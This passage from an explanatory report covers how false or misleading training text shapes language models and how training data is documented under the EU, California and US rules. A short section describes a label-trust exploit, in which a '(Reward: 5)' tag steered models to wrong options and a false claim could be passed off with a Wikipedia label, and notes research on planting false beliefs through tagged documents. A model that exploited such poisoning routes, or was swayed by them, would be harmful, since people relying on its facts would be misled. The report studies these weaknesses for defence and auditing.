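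Training on false text also caused other mistakes. Gemma's rate of correct choices fell by 26.4 points, but its rate of choosing the false capital rose by only 10.3, so most of the lost correct choices went to cities that the false text had never given as the capital. If some of the model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, together they can point to a third city.

A model can also pass the direct test and still make worse decisions. With 500 false statements per country in their training data, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those cases included 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5B model switched from the correct city to the false one, and 12 of the 18 on which the 1.5B model did. In these cases, false training had nearly erased the 0.5B model's preference for the true capital.

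Correcting the facts didn't always repair the decisions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu took a single model that had been trained on false statements in place of the true ones, then trained it on the true statements. It preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but picked the correct city on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A copy that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same training.

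The corrected model rarely picked the false capital, but its yes-or-no answers had become almost random, so it seems to have lost the ability to use the facts to answer such questions. When the original false statements had appeared alongside true ones, which is closer to a real corpus, the corrected model still picked the right city on 82.7% of boards.

### A false story without its number

Tian and Rizoiu also studied real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires.

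The researchers trained copies of a Qwen 3.5 model on text that included the misleading posts, corrected versions of the posts, or neutral passages. The posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They then gave the models 12 writing tasks, such as summarising the fires or briefing the public, and ran the experiment three times. The models trained on the misleading posts asserted in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with one answer after neutral training and three after corrected training. The count for the misleading posts varied widely between runs, at two, five and eight answers.

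Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false number, 183. One said that police had arrested 13 people for arson. Checking the models by searching for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

When Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording of the posts separately, the wording caused the false claims of arrests and the number had little effect. Text about "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers when it gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when it gave 183. Text that said 183 people had been charged led to no claims of arrests, although 41.7% of answers repeated the number.

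Measurements of corpus accuracy can miss this kind of error too. A claim checker that compares figures but not the relationship between them would accept "24 people were arrested for arson", the kind of sentence from which the models learned the false story.

### What direct questions miss

Companies and regulators often audit a model by asking it factual questions. In the capitals experiment, such an audit would have overstated the damage to decisions in some cases and missed it in others. A better audit would test each fact with several forms of question and with a task whose result depends on that fact, such as writing a briefing or choosing between options.

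The audit also needs a comparison model that had the same amount of training on true text. In one test by Tian and Rizoiu, training on false statements about capitals lowered a model's MMLU score by 4.39 percentage points, but training on true ones lowered it almost as much. The 0.31-point difference was not statistically significant. Without the comparison, an auditor might have blamed the drop on the false statements.

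The comparison matters in the bushfire case too, because models that hadn't been trained on misleading posts also made many errors. The researchers asked the models how many people had been charged and checked whether the answers fell on the correct side of two thresholds, 50 and 100. The models trained on misleading posts were wrong 86 times out of 96, compared with 68 times for those that had read only neutral text and 48 times for those trained on corrections.

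### Style as a sign of reliability

People can discount a claim if they know it comes from an unreliable source. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models usually learn from documents with no record of their origin, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by style.

In *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues tested which styles of text models favour. They invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them, so that a newspaper-style text might give one birthplace and a social media post another. After training on both, Llama 2 7B gave the newspaper's version the higher probability 60.7% of the time. It favoured newspapers over novels 63.9% of the time and well-spelled text over badly spelled text 59.5% of the time. In another family of models, the larger ones favoured newspaper style more strongly.

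Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that models favour styles that usually agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and made one group agree with most of the other text. The model then favoured that group's version of new facts, even where no other text supported it.

A preference like this helps when formal text is more accurate, but it could also increase the influence of a well-written falsehood that passed a quality classifier because of its style.

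### Labelling documents with their source

Developers could mark which text in a corpus is reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements marked with one of two meaningless tags. One tag appeared only on statements that agreed with other training examples, and the other only on statements that did not. When the model was later trained on new tagged statements, it made more use of those with the reliable tag, although nothing else showed which were true.

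The effect was small, and it first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. One test was a puzzling exception, because the model learned more from statements with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, labelled each document with its real web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. They put the domain in front of the text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, this raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2% to 38.5%, and the average over ten tests from 55.7% to 56.7%. They trained each model only once. Each test used at most 1,000 questions, so the TruthfulQA gain is within the margin of sampling error (about 4 points if the models' errors are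 independent).

The labels also let users steer the model. It got 60.9% right on a test of common sense when the address of a trivia site preceded each question, compared with 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues found that scrambled addresses worked too. The main benefit therefore seems to come from showing which documents belong together, so the developer may not need to rate the sources.

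Labels may be especially useful when much of the corpus is worthless. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that junk text reduces how much knowledge a model stores, and that labeling the good documents with their source reverses much of the loss. The models were small and were trained on artificial biographies.

Other work suggests that the details of the labels matter. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), only detailed labels noticeably sped up pretraining, so a label as coarse as "reliable" or "unreliable" might achieve little. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with labels did better on long prompts but worse on short ones, which give few clues about the kind of text. That could be a problem for users' questions, many of which are short and mention no source.

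A model can also rely on a label too much. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97–100% of questions from one test. Without the note, the models still answered most questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. If a model learned to believe any text marked as coming from Wikipedia, someone could exploit this by marking a false claim the same way.

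### Can labelled false text be useful?

Removing all false text would have drawbacks. A model that had never seen the claim that vaccines contain microchips might be worse at answering someone who believed it. If labels worked well enough, developers could keep such text and let the model learn that people make false claims without learning to treat them as true.

Some evidence suggests that labels can control when a model uses false information. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document began with the relevant fact in a special tag. The model learned to act on new false facts that appeared in the tag, and its scores on three general benchmarks barely changed. This method could help researchers test how models behave in situations that would be hard to stage.

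But the tag in that experiment was a signal to treat a claim as true. A warning would have to signal the opposite, and the model would have to retain it along with the claim. The bushfire models often repeated the story without its number, so a developer should check that a model doesn't repeat a false claim without its warning.

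## What do data documentation standards record?

Outside researchers made most of the measurements described so far, which was possible because the corpora were open. For a closed corpus, the public depends on what the developer chooses or is required to document. Voluntary documentation formats and recent laws cover where the data came from, how developers collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. They include very little about whether the text is true, reliable, neutral or varied in viewpoint.

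### Voluntary formats

The best-known format is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 and modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *Data Statements* for language data the same year, and Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google followed with *Data Cards* in 2022. In 2024 the industry group MLCommons released Croissant, a machine-readable format that lets search engines and training software load a dataset's description. An extension to Croissant adds fields for responsible AI.

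| Format | Main subjects | Closest it comes to accuracy, reliability, neutrality or viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | Purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, upkeep | Known errors, and whether a sample is representative |
| Data Statements | Dialect, speakers, annotators, setting, genre | Who produced the text |
| Data Cards | Sources, intended uses, processing, human labelling | Known limitations |
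| Croissant | Name, licence, files, structure | Nothing |
| Croissant's responsible-AI extension | Collection, labelling, uses, social impact | A free-text field for known biases |

None of these formats requires a number for any of the four properties. Datasheets mention political opinions only as sensitive information that the data might reveal about someone. A developer could fill in Croissant's bias field with a statement that is true of every web corpus, such as that web text may contain biases.

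Some of the questions also fit web text poorly. Elazar and colleagues point out that datasheets include a question about whether each item has a label, and Data Statements include one about the annotators' demographics. A web crawl usually has neither labels nor annotators, and nobody knows who wrote most of it.

Voluntary documentation is often missing. Zhao and colleagues found that 13 of 21 datasets collected in the real world lacked information on who gathered the data, where, and when. In an analysis of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, only 44.2% of models had a model card, the standard summary of a model and its performance.

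### Measuring what is in a corpus

An alternative is to measure a corpus's contents after its release. The first large example is the 2021 audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues. They recommend documenting a corpus's metadata (such as web domains and dates), its text, and the text that the filters removed.

One estimate of the pages' age uses the date when the Internet Archive first recorded each of a million web addresses. It places 92% of the pages between 2011 and 2019. However, the archive had records for only about 65% of the addresses, and it sometimes first records a page months after it was written.

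The audit found material that a description of the filters would not have revealed. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so much of that text is probably machine-translated. C4 also contained test questions that researchers use to evaluate models. In one test based on Wikipedia, 53.6% of the sentences appeared word for word in C4.

Dodge and colleagues also compared the words that appear near the names of ethnic groups. Of the words with a clear positive or negative sense, 73.2% were positive in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" and 65.7% in those that mentioned "Arab". Within C4, the gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera's. A model pretrained on C4 showed a bias in the same direction when it had to choose which of two people had done something good or bad. The researchers note that they haven't shown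 that the text caused the model's bias.

The most useful part of the audit may be its record of what the filters removed. C4's filter for "bad" words removed 30 million documents, which made up 7.6% of the documents that had passed the other filters but contained 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. Only 31% of a sample of the removed documents fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

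The list removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. Still, it doesn't explain most of the scarcity of African American English in C4. Such documents make up 0.07% of the corpus, and they would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. (The software that identified dialects learned from tweets, so it may miss African American authors who write formally.)

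*What's in My Big Data?*, a 2024 study by Elazar and colleagues, extended this approach to 16 analyses of ten corpora, using the same methods on each so that the results were comparable. More than 60% of the documents in The Pile had an exact duplicate, partly because its developers repeated some sources on purpose. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus behind Meta's first Llama model, also had one. The study estimated that C4 contains 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. In samples checked by hand, 99% of the email matches and 92% of the phone number matches were real.

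They also searched four of the corpora for 82 test sets. RedPajama contained one in full, but most did not appear in any of the four. None of the 16 analyses measured accuracy, source reliability or viewpoints, because the software only counts and searches for strings of text.

### The European Union's template

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

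On the form, developers first report how much data they used, in very wide bands. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. C4 and Dolma would fall in the same band, although Dolma is about 19 times as large. The blogger Maynard compared 11 published summaries and found that those for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only 3 billion parameters all listed the top band.

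In the next part of the form, on data sources, developers have to name each public dataset that supplies more than 3% of the public data of its type. They also have to give general descriptions of private datasets, user data and text generated by other models. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

The most useful field for measuring reliability is a list of the web domains that the developer's own crawlers visited, because anyone could match it against published reliability ratings. The list has to contain the top 10% of domains by amount of content. A company whose crawler reached as many domains as Common Crawl's did in August 2026 would have to list about 3.3 million. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

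The form requires domain names but not the amount of text from each domain, so a researcher could count low-rated sites but not calculate their share of the tokens. The field also excludes text from ready-made public datasets, including Common Crawl. A developer who used only Common Crawl would have to name the dataset but not the domains in it.

The Commission hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model to "assess the diversity of the data". Its concerns here are discrimination, language and culture. Developers use the form to report languages, and regional or demographic characteristics if they have that information readily available. The form has no field for viewpoints or accuracy.

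Developers also don't have to disclose the exact mixture of sources. The section on removing illegal content explicitly excludes methods of selecting data to make a model more capable, so it doesn't cover quality classifiers. Both the mixture and the classifier can greatly change the data a model learns from.

Another part of the AI Act does require training data for high-risk systems, such as those used in health care, to be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. But Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that checking representativeness would take a large random sample of the data or full access to it, and current disclosure rules provide neither.

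### What companies have published

Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

They scored these five on up to 242 items, such as whether the summary gave a contact address. Each item earned 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplied by a weight for its importance. Transparency scores ranged from 33% for Phi-4 to 93% for the Swiss Apertus models. One researcher scored the summaries and another checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreements. Their agreement is weaker evidence of repeatability than if two researchers had scored independently.

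A high score means that a developer filled in the form well, but the developer may still have revealed little. Bria AI scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness. It trains only on licensed data, for which the form requires few details.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the same Dublin research group, reports that none of the developers named the specific websites they crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't specify which crawls they used, so outsiders couldn't look up the pages.

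By early December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 training data summaries and judged that 46 other models needed one. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists grades for 64 of the 80. The six that got an A or A+ for transparency come from Pleias, OpenLLM France, Aleph Alpha and the Swiss AI Initiative, all much smaller than the leading companies. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness.

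OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical example. Its field for the most relevant domains lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites", but doesn't name any sites. It describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety" without defining quality. It states that the corpus "aims to provide broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage", which describes an intention and gives no measurement of the result.

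Companies may soon have to give better answers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, compares companies on a wider range of disclosures. The 2023 edition had ten indicators about data, including its size, its sources, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. Ten companies together earned 20% of the available points on these indicators. The 2025 edition changed the indicators, but training data was again among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Overall scores averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Companies earn points for disclosing information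 about a corpus, whatever it shows, so a company could earn full marks by documenting a very inaccurate corpus.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. The description must cover the sources of the datasets, their approximate size, how the developer cleaned them, and whether they include copyrighted, personal or synthetic data.

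Shen and colleagues traced how the bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. Lawmakers replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", allowed general ranges in place of exact numbers, and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft. One committee supported the bill partly because it expected disclosure to reduce bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), but none of the required items measures bias or accuracy.

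The first disclosures were brief. OpenAI stated that it uses publicly available data, synthetic data, and data from partners, users and human trainers. Google published one statement for all its generative AI services, including those in advertising and YouTube.

The law provides no standard disclosure form and doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to enforce it through a general law against unfair competition, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. To sue, private citizens would have to show that the missing disclosure itself had cost them money.

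### The US order on "unbiased AI"

US federal policy addresses neutrality directly but focuses on what models write. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, is that models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). People who disagree about DEI will probably disagree about what counts as neutral under this definition.

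The order sets no requirements for training data. It forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Developers can disclose a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or evaluations to show that they comply.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued procurement guidance requesting documents from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. A data card might describe the training corpus, but a vendor can supply a model or system card instead.

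Testing outputs makes sense for a buyer, because a model's answers don't depend on its corpus alone. But these tests can't show whether a slant came from the corpus, and the order gives developers no reason to find out.

### A sample record for C4

C4 is a good corpus for trying out a fuller record because many researchers have studied it. In the table, "not measured" means there seems to be no published figure for the whole corpus.

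| Field | Published measurement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 365 million documents, 156 billion tokens | Dodge and colleagues |
| Origin | One Common Crawl snapshot, April 2019 | Dodge and colleagues |
| Age of pages | 92% from 2011–2019 (estimate) | Dodge and colleagues |
| Server location | 51.3% in the United States | Dodge and colleagues |
| Dialect | 97.8% White-aligned English, 0.07% African American English | Dodge and colleagues |
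| Removed by word list | 30 million documents, 42 billion tokens | Calculated from Dodge and colleagues |
| Exact duplicates | None | Elazar and colleagues |
| Personal data | About 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers | Elazar and colleagues |
| Quality classifier | None, only rules | Mansour and Heckel |
| General diversity | Task2Vec coefficient of 0.237 | Miranda and colleagues |
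| Stance by topic | Strongly progressive on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion; fairly balanced on economics | *From Data to Model in Bias* |
| Ratio of left- to right-leaning documents | **Not measured** | – |
| Effective number of viewpoints | **Not measured** | – |
| Religious viewpoints | **Not measured** | – |
| Share of text from low-rated sites | **Not measured** | – |
| Share of false statements | **Not measured**, apart from a study of 12 medical claims | Jia and colleagues |
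| Share of sentences with biased wording | **Not measured** | – |

Most of the completed rows contain things that software can count. Most of the gaps are in the properties people mean when they ask for an objective or balanced corpus, even though C4 is public and researchers have had years to study it.

Source reliability would be the easiest gap to fill. C4 includes the web address of every page, so a researcher could match the addresses with published ratings. Biased wording would be the hardest to document because software still isn't good enough at detecting it.

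A good record would also include the method, date and error of each measurement. For instance, the figure of 0.07% would look far more certain than it is without the note that the dialect software was trained on tweets.

### Trade secrets, cost and gaming

Companies object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. In 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013 partly on these grounds. The concern is reasonable for a detailed list of sources and proportions, because developers spend a lot of money working these out, but it is much weaker for summary measurements. A competitor would learn little about how to build a corpus from knowing that 4% of the corpus's tokens come from low-rated sites, or that it has 1.8 effective sides on immigration.

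Legal risk may be a stronger motive for secrecy. Shen and colleagues argue that a company that names its sources is easier for copyright holders to sue, so it can be rational to accept a small fine for disclosing too little. One solution is to give an independent auditor access to the corpus and publish only the measurements.

Cost is not a good reason for a large developer to skip these measurements, since one machine is enough for simple counts and checking a good sample of claims could cost as little as $10,000. The best summaries under the EU rules come from small organisations, so a shortage of staff can't explain why the largest companies' summaries are vague, though small open developers have the advantage that they often use public datasets that are easy to name. Repeating every measurement for each new version of a corpus could still burden a start-up.

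A developer who could choose the unit of counting could game a measure of balance. Suppose a corpus has 95 articles on one side of a dispute and 5 on the other, each 2,000 tokens long. The developer adds 90 comments of 50 tokens each for the smaller side. Each side now has 95 documents, so the effective number of sides, counted by document, rises from 1.22 to 2, which is perfect balance. But the smaller side still has only 7% of the tokens, and counted by token the effective number is 1.29.

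Fixing the unit in advance would prevent this trick but not others, such as adding badly argued articles for the smaller side. It would be better for an auditor to draw a random sample after the developer has finished the corpus, and to use some measures the developer didn't know about beforehand.

Someone also has to check the published figures. Shen and colleagues compare data disclosures with American food labels, which inspired many of the proposals for data documentation. When regulators tested random products in 1994, 48% had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content. The regulators later abandoned random testing.

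Auditing a corpus is hard because the developer could show the auditor a different corpus from the one it used. Researchers are working on a cryptographic solution, in which the developer would publish a digital fingerprint of the corpus before training, then prove afterwards that every training step used only data matching it. The proof would not reveal the text, but researchers have not yet made it efficient enough for large models.
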